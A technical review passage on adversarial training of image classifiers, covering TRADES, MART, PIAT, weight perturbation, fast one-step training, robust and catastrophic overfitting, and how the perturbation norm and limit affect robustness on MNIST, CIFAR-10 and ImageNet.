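Robust classification seems to need larger networks than ordinary classification. A simple boundary may separate the images of two classes but still cut through the balls of allowed perturbations around them, and a boundary that avoids these balls has to be more complicated. To test this on MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny network, with two filters in its first layer, four in its second and then a layer of 64 units, and repeatedly doubled its size.

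Even the small networks classified digits accurately after standard training, but after PGD training with a perturbation limit of 0.3, they predicted the same class for every image. No attack can change such a network's prediction, so its accuracy on ten equally common classes is always 10%. Larger networks avoided this failure, and their loss on adversarial images kept falling with size. The same happened with the wider network on CIFAR-10.

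In the CIFAR-10 table, widening the network raised clean accuracy more than robust accuracy. With PGD training, clean accuracy rose by 7.9 points, while accuracy under 20-step PGD rose by only 2.1. Both networks remained far from fitting the task, so the experiment shows that small networks limit robustness but provides no evidence that width alone would solve the robustness problem.

Mądry and colleagues concluded that larger networks are less vulnerable to transfer attacks, but their figures support this only in part. When they transferred PGD images between two adversarially trained copies of the same network, accuracy was 57.7% for the simple network and 64.2% for the wide one. Between copies with standard training, accuracy was 6.6% for the simple network and 0.0% for the wide one.

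### TRADES

Plain PGD training does not distinguish between two kinds of failure. The network may misclassify an image even before an attack, or it may classify the image correctly but change its answer under attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate them:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of images that the network misclassifies without any change. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the boundary with another class. Robust error is the sum of the two, the share of images that the network either already misclassifies or would misclassify after some allowed change. For the wide, adversarially trained network in the table above, natural error is 12.7% and robust error under 20-step PGD is 54.2%, so boundary error is at least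 41.5% and accounts for most of the robust error.

Zhang and colleagues derived an upper bound on robust error from this split, and based a training method on it, called TRADES. Its loss has a separate term for each kind of error:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over allowed δ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. The accuracy term, L(f(x), y), is the ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image. The consistency term measures how far an attack can move the network's output from its output on the clean image. Zhang and colleagues write this term with a general loss function and use 1/λ for the weight β. The usual implementation uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

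KL(p ‖ q) = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + … + p_K log(p_K/q_K), where K is the number of classes.

It is zero when the distributions are equal. If an attack changes the output from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is 0.23.

The attack inside TRADES maximises the divergence between the classifier's predictions on the clean and perturbed images, whereas plain PGD training maximises the loss for the correct label. The attack cannot start at the clean image, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero there. Zhang and colleagues therefore first add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. Because the divergence does not depend on the label, TRADES can also use unlabelled images for this term.

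The weight β sets the balance between the two terms. Zhang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, and measured robust accuracy with 20 steps of PGD at 0.031:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β rises, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 1 point and lowers clean accuracy by 2. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.1, raising β over the same range increased robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points, probably because the task is easier.

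On a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, TRADES with β = 6 had 84.9% accuracy on clean images and 56.6% under 20-step PGD. Zhang and colleagues measured 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' model. With β = 1, TRADES beat that model on both measures, with 88.6% and 49.1%. Increasing the attack on the β = 6 network to 1,000 steps lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points, so the 56.6% did not depend on stopping PGD early. TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which attackers could see only the networks' outputs. The average L2 change needed to fool it was 11.41% larger than for the runner-up.

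### MART

The consistency term in TRADES treats every image alike. If the network already misclassifies a clean image, the term still rewards it for keeping the same output under attack, and so for being consistently wrong. MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) treats these images differently. Its loss has the form

loss on the attacked image + λ · (1 − p) · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ),

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class on the clean image, and λ is a fixed weight. An image that the network classifies correctly with p = 0.9 gets a factor of 0.1, and one with p = 0.2 gets a factor of 0.8. Training thus puts eight times as much weight on consistency for the image that the network finds difficult.

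On its own, this would make the problem of consistent errors worse. But MART computes its main loss on the attacked image with the true label, as plain PGD training does, so a wrong answer still produces a high loss. This main loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty on the most probable wrong class, which widens the gap in probability between the correct class and that wrong one.

### The methods compared on equal terms

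TRADES's lead of almost ten points over the 2017 model comes from separate training runs with different settings. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, provide a fairer comparison. They trained each method on the same networks and the same data, without extra images, using ten PGD steps at 8/255 to generate the attacks. They then tested the results with AutoAttack, which is stronger than plain PGD. These are their CIFAR-10 figures, where the ResNet-18 columns use the checkpoint (saved set of weights) with the highest accuracy under PGD:

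| Method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-32-10, clean | WideResNet-32-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 84.28% | 46.33% | 86.87% | 47.78% |
| TRADES (β = 6) | 82.39% | 48.04% | 82.13% | 50.38% |
| MART | 81.91% | 47.45% | 81.57% | 49.58% |
| CFA | 82.80% | 48.40% | 86.44% | 52.96% |
| PIAT with NMSE | 80.96% | 48.80% | 85.04% | 53.83% |

Under AutoAttack, TRADES beats plain PGD training by 1.7 points on the smaller network and 2.6 on the larger, but has lower clean accuracy on both. The choice of attack explains part of the difference from earlier results. Under 20-step PGD, TRADES led by 6.4 points on the larger network.

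MART and TRADES perform similarly in these tests. MART does slightly better under PGD on both networks but slightly worse under AutoAttack. The order varies on other data, though with ResNet-18, MART leads by 0.2 points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.4 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

CFA adjusts the training settings for each class. PIAT, or parameter interpolation adversarial training, is the proposal by Liu and colleagues. They noticed that robust accuracy swings up and down early in training, and found on a small artificial dataset that sudden drops coincided with rapid shifts in the boundary between classes. PIAT damps these shifts by mixing the old and new weights at the end of each epoch:

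θ′ₙ = λ · θ′ₙ₋₁ + (1 − λ) · θₙ, with λ = (n + 1)/(n + 10)

Here θₙ is the set of weights at the end of epoch n, and θ′ₙ is the mixture that the next epoch starts from. The old weights make up 18% of the mixture after the first epoch, half after the eighth and 93% after the 120th. The network can therefore change quickly at first but only slowly later, which also reduces overfitting.

The accompanying loss term, NMSE (normalised mean square error), compares the network's scores on the clean and attacked images after scaling each vector of scores to length 1. If an attack changes the scores from (2, 4) to (1, 2), the penalty is zero because their proportions haven't changed. As in MART, the term is multiplied by 1 − p.

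Most of PIAT's gain in robustness seems to come from mixing the weights. On the larger network, adding the mixing step to TRADES raised its AutoAttack accuracy from 50.38% to 53.73%, almost the same as the 53.83% for PIAT with NMSE. The NMSE version had better clean accuracy, 85.04% against 82.08%. But mixing added only 0.57 points to plain PGD training.

PIAT's lead over CFA is also small. On ResNet-18 it is 0.4 points, or 40 of the 10,000 test images, and PIAT's clean accuracy is 1.8 points lower than CFA's. Zhang and colleagues reported a spread of about 0.3 points in robust accuracy for TRADES at β = 5, so this lead could easily be partly due to chance.

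### How adversarial training changes the network's function

An attack succeeds when a small change in the image causes a large change in the scores. Adversarial training can be described as limiting this amplification around the training images. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) made this description precise in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*.

Close to an image x, a network with ReLU units is exactly linear, because the same units stay active:

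f(x + δ) = f(x) + Jδ

In this formula, f gives the raw scores, and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each score changes with each pixel value. The operator norm of J is the largest size of Jv over all changes v of size 1. When both sizes are L2 norms, it equals the largest singular value of J. For example, if J stretches changes by a factor of 3 in one direction and leaves them the same size in every other, its operator norm is 3, and an attacker who can change the image by at most ε can move the scores by at most 3ε.

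Suppose the attacker tries to move the scores as far as possible from their values on the clean image. As long as the whole ball lies within one linear region, the greatest distance is ε times the operator norm of J, so training the network to keep this distance small penalises the operator norm. Roth and colleagues proved that PGD training with such a loss is equivalent to this penalty for the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, in the limit of very large PGD steps. Under these conditions, PGD becomes a version of the power method, which finds a matrix's largest singular value by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose.

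The theorem does not exactly cover the standard training loop, which uses cross-entropy and a ball that may span many linear regions. The consistency term in TRADES is closer to the theorem's loss because both compare the outputs on clean and attacked images.

Roth and colleagues' experiments suggest that the result is still a good approximation. They trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 and computed the Jacobian's singular values for 200 test images. Both adversarial training and a direct penalty on the largest singular value strongly reduced these values. When Roth and colleagues adjusted the penalty to match the clean accuracy of adversarial training, the two methods produced equally robust networks. They found the same on a WideResNet-28-10. The networks also stayed close to linear throughout a ball of the size used in training, so the theorem's assumption roughly holds after training.

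Where the penalty applies matters a great deal. An older method penalises the norms of the network's weight matrices, which limits amplification for all inputs, including those that look nothing like photographs, but it hardly improved robustness. Adversarial training enlarged the linear regions around real images but not around random inputs.

Adversarial training also changes the direction of the gradient. Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020), in *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*, considered two images from different classes and a classifier that is linear around both. Under some further conditions, the sum of the two images' distances to the boundary equals the distance between the images times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line joining them. The sum is largest when the gradient points straight from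 one image to the other. They found that networks trained with PGD were closer to this alignment than networks with standard training, although the most robust network was not always the closest.

Copying the visible features of a robust network is not enough to make another network robust. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network had, besides the threshold filters described earlier, an output layer that appeared to make it less likely to predict easily attacked classes. They built these features into a network by hand and trained it without adversarial images. A simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

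## Overfitting in adversarial training, and the failure of cheap attacks

Adversarial training can fail in two ways that researchers call overfitting, whereas training an ordinary image classifier for longer than necessary rarely does much harm. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy keeps rising on training images but falls on test images. In catastrophic overfitting, which affects training with one-step attacks, the network suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks, even on the training images.

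### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with a WideResNet-28-10 and tracked robust accuracy over 200 epochs (passes through the training set). They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by 10 at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Clean accuracy was 86.1% at the peak and 86.6% at the end, so it alone would not have revealed the decline.

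The same happened on every dataset they tried, under both norms. These are some of their results for PGD training, converted from error rates:

| Dataset | Limit | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | L-infinity 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| SVHN | L2 0.5 | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 0.5 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
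| CIFAR-100 | L2 0.5 | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet figures are the least certain. Rice and colleagues obtained them by continuing to train a released ResNet-50, and its final accuracy varied by about nine points between epochs. The other networks, apart from the WideResNet, were pre-activation ResNet-18s, a variant that reorders the operations inside each block.

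The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint from when robust accuracy peaked. The "best" column overstates the benefit because its checkpoints were chosen using the test images. Rice and colleagues instead held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images to choose a checkpoint for a ResNet-18. Its robust accuracy on the test set was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

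Early stopping also changes how plain PGD training compares with newer methods. With early stopping, it reached 57.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD, slightly above the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. TRADES also overfits, and when Rice and colleagues trained it for the full 200 epochs, its accuracy under their slightly stronger attack fell from 55.0% to 49.4%.

Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match almost all the recent gains over plain PGD training. This holds for the PGD tests then in use, but TRADES still led by 1.7 to 2.6 points in the AutoAttack comparison by Liu and colleagues. Most of TRADES's original ten-point lead over the 2017 model therefore seems to come from the choice of checkpoint, and a smaller part from the method.

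### Explanations of robust overfitting

Robust accuracy usually starts to decline after the learning rate drops, so the schedule might be the cause. Rice and colleagues tried several smoother schedules on CIFAR-10, but robust accuracy still declined under all of them and peaked lower than with the abrupt cut. On SVHN, where they started with a lower learning rate, the decline began before any cut.

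Choosing a smaller network to suit the data would reduce robustness without solving the overfitting. When Rice and colleagues varied the width of a WideResNet, they found a large gap between best and final robust accuracy at every size, and the best accuracy kept improving with width.

A shortage of data is a better-supported explanation for this overfitting. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by a standard classifier, and the best robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 rose to 59.8%. Accuracy late in training fluctuated widely but did not steadily decline as it usually does. Adding data was the only remedy they tested that clearly improved on early stopping, and later work extended the method to generated images.

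*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) relates overfitting to how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the weights. The paper measures this by shifting a trained network's weights by varying amounts in a random direction, attacking the images afresh at each point and plotting the loss. If the loss barely changes, the loss landscape is flat. In a ResNet-18, the landscape was flat until test robustness peaked at epoch 103, then grew steadily sharper as the gap between training and test robustness widened. By epoch 200, robust accuracy was 84% on training images and 43% on test images.

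Earlier researchers looked for this relationship but did not find it. They attacked only the original network and reused the same adversarial images after shifting its weights, which underestimates the loss.

Flatness predicts the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images better than it predicts robustness, since a network can have a small gap simply because it has not learned much. Early stopping gave the flattest loss landscape of the methods compared, but not the highest robust accuracy on test images, because the network had reached only about 60% robust accuracy on its training images.

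*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis by Lin (2025), attributes ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting to networks' tendency to memorise particular training patterns too strongly. This is compatible with the benefit of extra data, but it does not explain why robust overfitting is gradual and catastrophic overfitting is abrupt.

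### Augmentation and weight averaging

Data augmentation makes memorisation harder by altering the training images. Cutout blanks out a random patch of each image, so the network cannot depend on one small region. Mixup blends two images and their labels, which encourages the network's output to change smoothly between them. Rice and colleagues compared both with penalties on the size of the weights, using the best setting they found for each. These are the robust accuracies of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

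| Remedy | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| L1 penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| L2 penalty on the weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |

Cutout and mixup reduced the decline but hardly raised the peak. Making them stronger prevented the network from learning the training images well, so neither replaced early stopping.

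Weight averaging changes the network instead of the images. In stochastic weight averaging, one copy of the network trains as usual, while a second copy stores the average of the first copy's weights over successive epochs. If a weight swings between 0.8 and 1.2, its average stays near 1.0. The trainer keeps the averaged copy. PIAT, described in the previous section, instead continues training from its mixture of old and new weights.

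Liu and colleagues prove that late in PIAT training, when the old weights dominate the mixture, the network's predictions after mixing stay close to those of the previous epoch. This explains why the network changes slowly, but the same argument would also apply to a network that had already overfitted. Their training curves for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are stronger evidence. Several established methods still lost robust accuracy late in training, but PIAT largely avoided the decline.

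### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) tries to flatten the loss landscape directly. It adds a second attacker, who shifts the network's weights by v to raise the loss over the whole batch:

minimise over θ the maximum over allowed v of the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ]

subject to ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖θₗ‖ for every layer l.

The limit is relative to the size of each layer's weights because the effect of a fixed-size shift depends on the scale of the weights. In a network with ReLU units, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the output unchanged, but it changes how much a shift of a given size in either layer affects the output.

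With the default settings, each training update has three stages:

1. Attack the images with ten PGD steps, as usual.
2. Hold the attacked images fixed, and take one gradient step on the weights in the direction that raises the batch's loss. This gives v.
3. Compute the training gradient at the shifted weights θ + v, take the training step, and then subtract v again.

The shift cancels out of the final weights, so the update is

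θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ + v),

where η is the learning rate. The network thus moves in the direction that lowers the loss at the worst nearby weights. The extra gradient calculation adds about 8% to training time.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, AWP with γ = 0.005 raised the best accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.79% to 55.39%. In another experiment, with γ = 0.01, the final accuracy was 54.73%, compared with 44.44% for plain PGD training. AWP therefore raises peak accuracy and reduces the later decline. The gains also hold under AutoAttack, where AWP increased the accuracy of WideResNet-34-10 from 52.60% to 54.04% with PGD training and from 53.08% to 56.17% with TRADES.

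Two further experiments tested the explanation. Random weight shifts flattened the landscape only when they were more than a hundred times as large as the adversarial ones, and shifts of that size disrupted training so much that robustness fell. Increasing γ to 0.02 gave AWP its flattest landscape and smallest gap, but accuracy fell on both training and test images, so flatness helps only while the network can still fit its training images.

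### The cost of multi-step attacks

An attack with K steps adds K forward and backward passes to each weight update, so training with seven-step PGD should take about eight times as long as standard training. Shafahi and colleagues found that it took nearly seven times as long for a WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10, with 90 hours for PGD training and 13 for standard training. An earlier group used 128 GPUs and 30 attack steps for ImageNet.

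Shafahi and colleagues avoided most of this cost with "free" adversarial training. A single backward pass can produce the gradients for both the weights and the image, but ordinary PGD training uses only one of the two each time. Free training uses both:

1. Add the current change δ to a batch of images, and run one forward and backward pass.
2. Use the weight gradient to update the network.
3. Use the image gradient to move δ by ε · sign(g), and clip it to the L-infinity ball.
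4. Repeat this m times on the same batch, then carry δ over to the next batch.

Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of passes the same as in standard training. However, the network trains on the same images several times in a row, which lowers clean accuracy as m grows. On CIFAR-10, m = 2 gave 91.45% accuracy on clean images and 33.92% under 20-step PGD, while m = 8 gave 85.96% and 46.82%. The m = 8 run took 13 hours, and its accuracy under PGD slightly exceeded the 45.84% from seven-step PGD training.

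Free training did less well on ImageNet. At 4/255, a ResNet-50 trained with m = 4 reached 31.8% robust accuracy after 50 hours on four GPUs. Two-step PGD training took 174 hours but brought the same network to 36.3%, with higher clean accuracy. Researchers still use free training where speed matters, as in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

### Fast training with a random start

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to the one-step FGSM attack, which most researchers had dismissed for training. They suspected that free training worked mainly because each attack started from a nonzero perturbation. So they drew a random starting point from the whole L-infinity ball, took an FGSM step of 10/255, and clipped the total perturbation to 8/255. This needs two gradient calculations per batch, one for the attack and one for the weights.

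They compared several methods on CIFAR-10 with the same ResNet-18 and the same hardware. The robust accuracies come from 50-step PGD with ten restarts:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
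| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues described fast training as just as effective as PGD training, but in their table this holds only against the older published result of 45.8%. With the same network and schedule, PGD training was 4.6 points more robust.

Only part of the speedup comes from the one-step attack. Wong and colleagues also used half-precision arithmetic and a cyclic learning rate, which rises and then falls over a short run. With both techniques, fast training reached 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, and PGD training reached it in 17. The original PGD code, with a different network, took 83 hours on their hardware.

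The gains on ImageNet were clearer. At 2/255, fast training reached 43.4% robust accuracy in 12 hours, and free training reached 43.3% in 52 hours. At 4/255, fast training reached 30.2% and free training reached 31.1% in the same times. But fast training had lower clean accuracy at both limits, by 3.5 and 5 points.

Weak attacks can produce networks that only look robust, so Wong and colleagues also used exact verification on small MNIST networks. They proved robust accuracy of 96.8% for fast training and 96.7% for PGD training at a perturbation limit of 0.1, which is an easy case.

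### Catastrophic overfitting

Two of the networks in the table above have good clean accuracy but no robust accuracy, a failure that develops suddenly during training. In an experiment from *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM at 8/255 gained robustness normally until about epoch 13. Its test accuracy under ten-step PGD then collapsed, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped on both training and test images. Measuring accuracy under FGSM alone would therefore have shown a large improvement. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) notes that the loss of robustness can take only a few weight updates.

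FGSM relies on the loss being close to linear across the ball, and the network can exploit this by bending the loss so that the attack overshoots. Suppose the loss at a distance t along the FGSM direction is

L(t) = L₀ + 4h · t(ε − t)/ε², for t between 0 and ε.

The slope at t = 0 is positive, so FGSM takes its full step to t = ε, where the loss has returned to its starting value, L₀. The loss peaks at L₀ + h when t = ε/2, and multi-step PGD can find this peak. Training on FGSM images never penalises it, so h can grow without limit.

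Wong and colleagues found signs of this in their collapsed networks. PGD's changes to individual pixel values tended to lie between zero and the limit, ε, whereas on a network that had not collapsed, they clustered near ε. Without a random start, FGSM changes each pixel value by −ε, 0 or ε, so training never covers the values in between. A step of 2ε from a random start has a similar problem, because clipping puts nearly every change at the limit.

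A random start makes the collapse less likely but does not rule it out. When Rice and colleagues used the recommended step of 10/255 with a long schedule, the network eventually collapsed, and they had to reduce the step to 7/255. Larger limits make the problem worse. In Lin's experiments at 16/255, FGSM with a random start failed at epoch 9.

The curved loss explains why FGSM stops working, but not why the loss becomes curved so abruptly. Lin points to abnormal adversarial examples, on which the attack lowers the loss it is meant to raise and fails to mislead the network. Training on these images further distorts the boundary between classes, which produces more of them. This feedback could explain the speed of the collapse, and Lin found that preventing such examples from forming also prevented the collapse.

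*ZeroGrad* (2021) instead attributes the collapse to very small, unstable image gradients. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny change in the gradient can reverse a large part of the attack. Two remedies based on this idea prevented the collapse with little extra training time. The explanations are compatible, since gradients that change direction easily also indicate that the loss is not linear.

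### Remedies for catastrophic overfitting

GradAlign, which *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced, penalises the loss of linearity directly. It compares the image gradient at the clean image x with the gradient at a random point x + η in the ball:

penalty = 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) )

If the loss is linear, the two gradients are the same and the penalty is zero. For gradients of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.4. The trainer adds the penalty to the FGSM loss with a weight of 0.2. The penalty depends only on the directions of the gradients, so shrinking the gradients does not reduce it.

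GradAlign prevented the collapse at larger perturbation limits and narrowed the gap to ten-step PGD training. This is good evidence for the linearity explanation, because restoring local linearity removed the failure. But reducing GradAlign's penalty requires differentiating the gradients themselves. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) objects that such remedies can take as long as multi-step training, even though one-step attacks are used to save time.

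In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) proposed N-FGSM, which adds stronger random noise to the image before the FGSM step and does not clip the result back to the ball. In their experiments, it matched or exceeded GradAlign and ran three times as fast.

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reached a similar method in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* by simplifying GradAlign. Aligning the network's scores instead of its gradients halved the training time and improved the results. They then found they could drop the alignment and keep only the noise. An explicit penalty on curvature is therefore sufficient but not necessary. The noise may itself keep the loss close to linear by exposing the network to many more points around each image.

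Lin's regulariser adds a term to the training loss that discourages abnormal adversarial examples. In the experiment at 16/255, this prevented the collapse seen with ordinary random-start FGSM. Lin later traced catastrophic overfitting to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", ways of resisting the training attack without becoming robust, and disrupted them by perturbing the weights during training. This resembles AWP but targets a different failure. New methods are still appearing, and *SORA* (2026) describes random-start FGSM and GradAlign, among other methods.

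### What to monitor during training

Rice and colleagues give a simple way to tell the two failures apart. A stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting. Robust overfitting appears only on images the network has not trained on, because the network still resists the training attack on the training images.

Robust overfitting can also occur without catastrophic overfitting. When Rice and colleagues trained a network with the smaller FGSM step of 7/255, catastrophic overfitting did not occur, but the network's robust accuracy still fell from 46.3% to 40.2%.

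Anyone training with a one-step attack should regularly run PGD on some training images. Wong and colleagues found that five PGD steps on a single batch at the end of each epoch were enough to detect a collapse. FGSM accuracy is also worth recording, since the clearest warning is a sudden rise in FGSM accuracy together with a fall in PGD accuracy.

Stopping at the first sign of collapse leaves the network only partly trained. In Wong and colleagues' tests without a random start, this gave 38.86% robust accuracy but only 71.14% clean accuracy. If the collapse comes early, restarting with a different step size or different noise is likely to give a better network.

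To guard against robust overfitting, the trainer should measure PGD accuracy on held-out images after every epoch and save the checkpoint with the highest value. A single batch is enough to detect a collapse to zero, but it is too small to rank two good checkpoints reliably. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 4 points with 128 images and 1.6 points with 1,000.

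## Choosing the norm and the strength

The choice of norm and limit ε can matter more than the choice between plain PGD training and TRADES. MadryLab's *robustness* library includes ResNet-50 checkpoints trained under both norms at several limits. MadryLab trained them all with the same settings, so the differences between them mostly reflect the norm and ε.

### The same network at several limits

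The table shows ImageNet accuracy for standard and L-infinity training. Where a cell has two figures, the first is accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and the second is accuracy under 100 steps. The step size is 2.5ε divided by the number of steps.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.13% | 0.04% / 0.03% | 0.01% / 0.01% | 0.01% / 0.01% |
| L-infinity 4/255 | 62.42% | 33.58% / 33.38% | 13.13% / 12.73% | 1.53% / 1.37% |
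| L-infinity 8/255 | 47.91% | 33.06% / 33.03% | 19.63% / 19.52% | 5.00% / 4.82% |

The two figures are so close that MadryLab did not try longer attacks. This suggests that PGD had levelled off.

Doubling the training limit from 4/255 to 8/255 raised accuracy against attacks at 8/255 by almost 7 points, but it did not improve accuracy at 4/255 and lowered clean accuracy by 14.5 points. An attack at 4/255 lowers accuracy by only 15 points for the network trained at 8/255, compared with 29 for the one trained at 4/255. But because the network trained at 8/255 has much lower clean accuracy, the two are about equally accurate under that attack. Someone who expects attacks of at most 4/255 therefore has no reason to train at 8/255.

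MadryLab did no tuning and estimates that better settings would add a few points. A gain of that size could easily change which network is ahead at 4/255, but it is unlikely to make up 14.5 points of clean accuracy.

The ImageNet network trained at an L2 limit of 3.0 has 57.90% clean accuracy. Under 100-step PGD, its accuracy falls to 50.67% at an L2 limit of 1.0, 43.02% at 2.0 and 35.09% at 3.0. The 35.09% figure is not comparable with the 33.38% at L-infinity 4/255.

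The library has a fuller set of L2 networks for CIFAR-10. These are their accuracies under 100-step PGD:

| L2 limit in training | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 95.25% | 7.34% | 0.14% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0.25 | 92.77% | 81.19% | 62.13% | 20.66% | 0.46% |
| 0.5 | 90.83% | 82.31% | 70.11% | 40.22% | 4.97% |
| 1.0 | 81.62% | 75.53% | 68.61% | 52.61% | 18.05% |

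Here, training at a slightly larger limit than the expected attack does help. The network trained at 0.5 is about a point more accurate against attacks at 0.25 than the network trained at 0.25. Raising the training limit from 0.5 to 1.0 follows the ImageNet pattern, reducing accuracy at 0.5 and lowering clean accuracy by 9 points. The library's L-infinity network for CIFAR-10, trained at 8/255, has 87.03% clean accuracy, 53.29% accuracy under attack at 8/255 and 17.62% at 16/255.

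### Very small limits

When ε is very small, the linear approximation behind FGSM holds across the whole ball. With g again standing for the image gradient, the highest loss is approximately

L + ε‖g‖₁ under an L-infinity limit, and L + ε‖g‖₂ under an L2 limit.

Adversarial training then amounts to standard training plus a small penalty on the gradient, and the penalty vanishes as ε approaches zero.

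Training with even a small limit can greatly improve robustness with little loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, training at an L2 limit of 0.25 raised accuracy at that limit from 7% to 81% and lowered clean accuracy by only 2.5 points. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, found an even smaller loss on easier tasks. On photographs of ten people's faces, training at L-infinity 4/255 raised accuracy under 20-step PGD at that limit from 1.7% to 85.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 98.9% to 97.5%. On American road signs, clean accuracy rose from 98.69% to 99.13%, a difference of only five images out of 1,148.

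The protection does not extend far beyond the training limit. The CIFAR-10 network trained at 0.25 keeps only 21% accuracy at 1.0.

### Limits at which training fails

If ε is large enough, training from random weights makes no progress. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) found that this happens on MNIST above an L-infinity limit of about 0.35, where the loss stays high even on the training images. They tried other architectures, optimisers, learning rates and PGD settings, but none made much difference. The network may end up predicting the same class for every image, as the tiny MNIST networks described earlier did.

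Part of the difficulty is in the optimisation, because training succeeds from better starting weights. Shaeiri and colleagues took a network already robust at 0.3 and trained it for five more epochs at 0.4. It reached 98% accuracy on clean digits and 90% at 0.4, whereas a network trained only at 0.3 had 15% at 0.4. Starting from a network with standard training did not work.

To explain this, they plotted the loss along the straight line from the starting weights to the final ones. For small ε the curve was convex, so following the gradient leads to the minimum. For large ε it was not convex from a random start, but close to convex when training started from robust weights. This fits the results, although a single line shows very little of a high-dimensional space.

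Another approach is to raise ε gradually. On MNIST, increasing it by 0.01 every epoch from zero gave 91% accuracy at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, Shaeiri and colleagues tried several such schedules without success. Starting from a robust network did work there, but with much weaker results. The first row below is the MadryLab checkpoint:

| CIFAR-10 training | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
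| 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

The last network is barely usable, since it misclassifies two-thirds of unaltered images.

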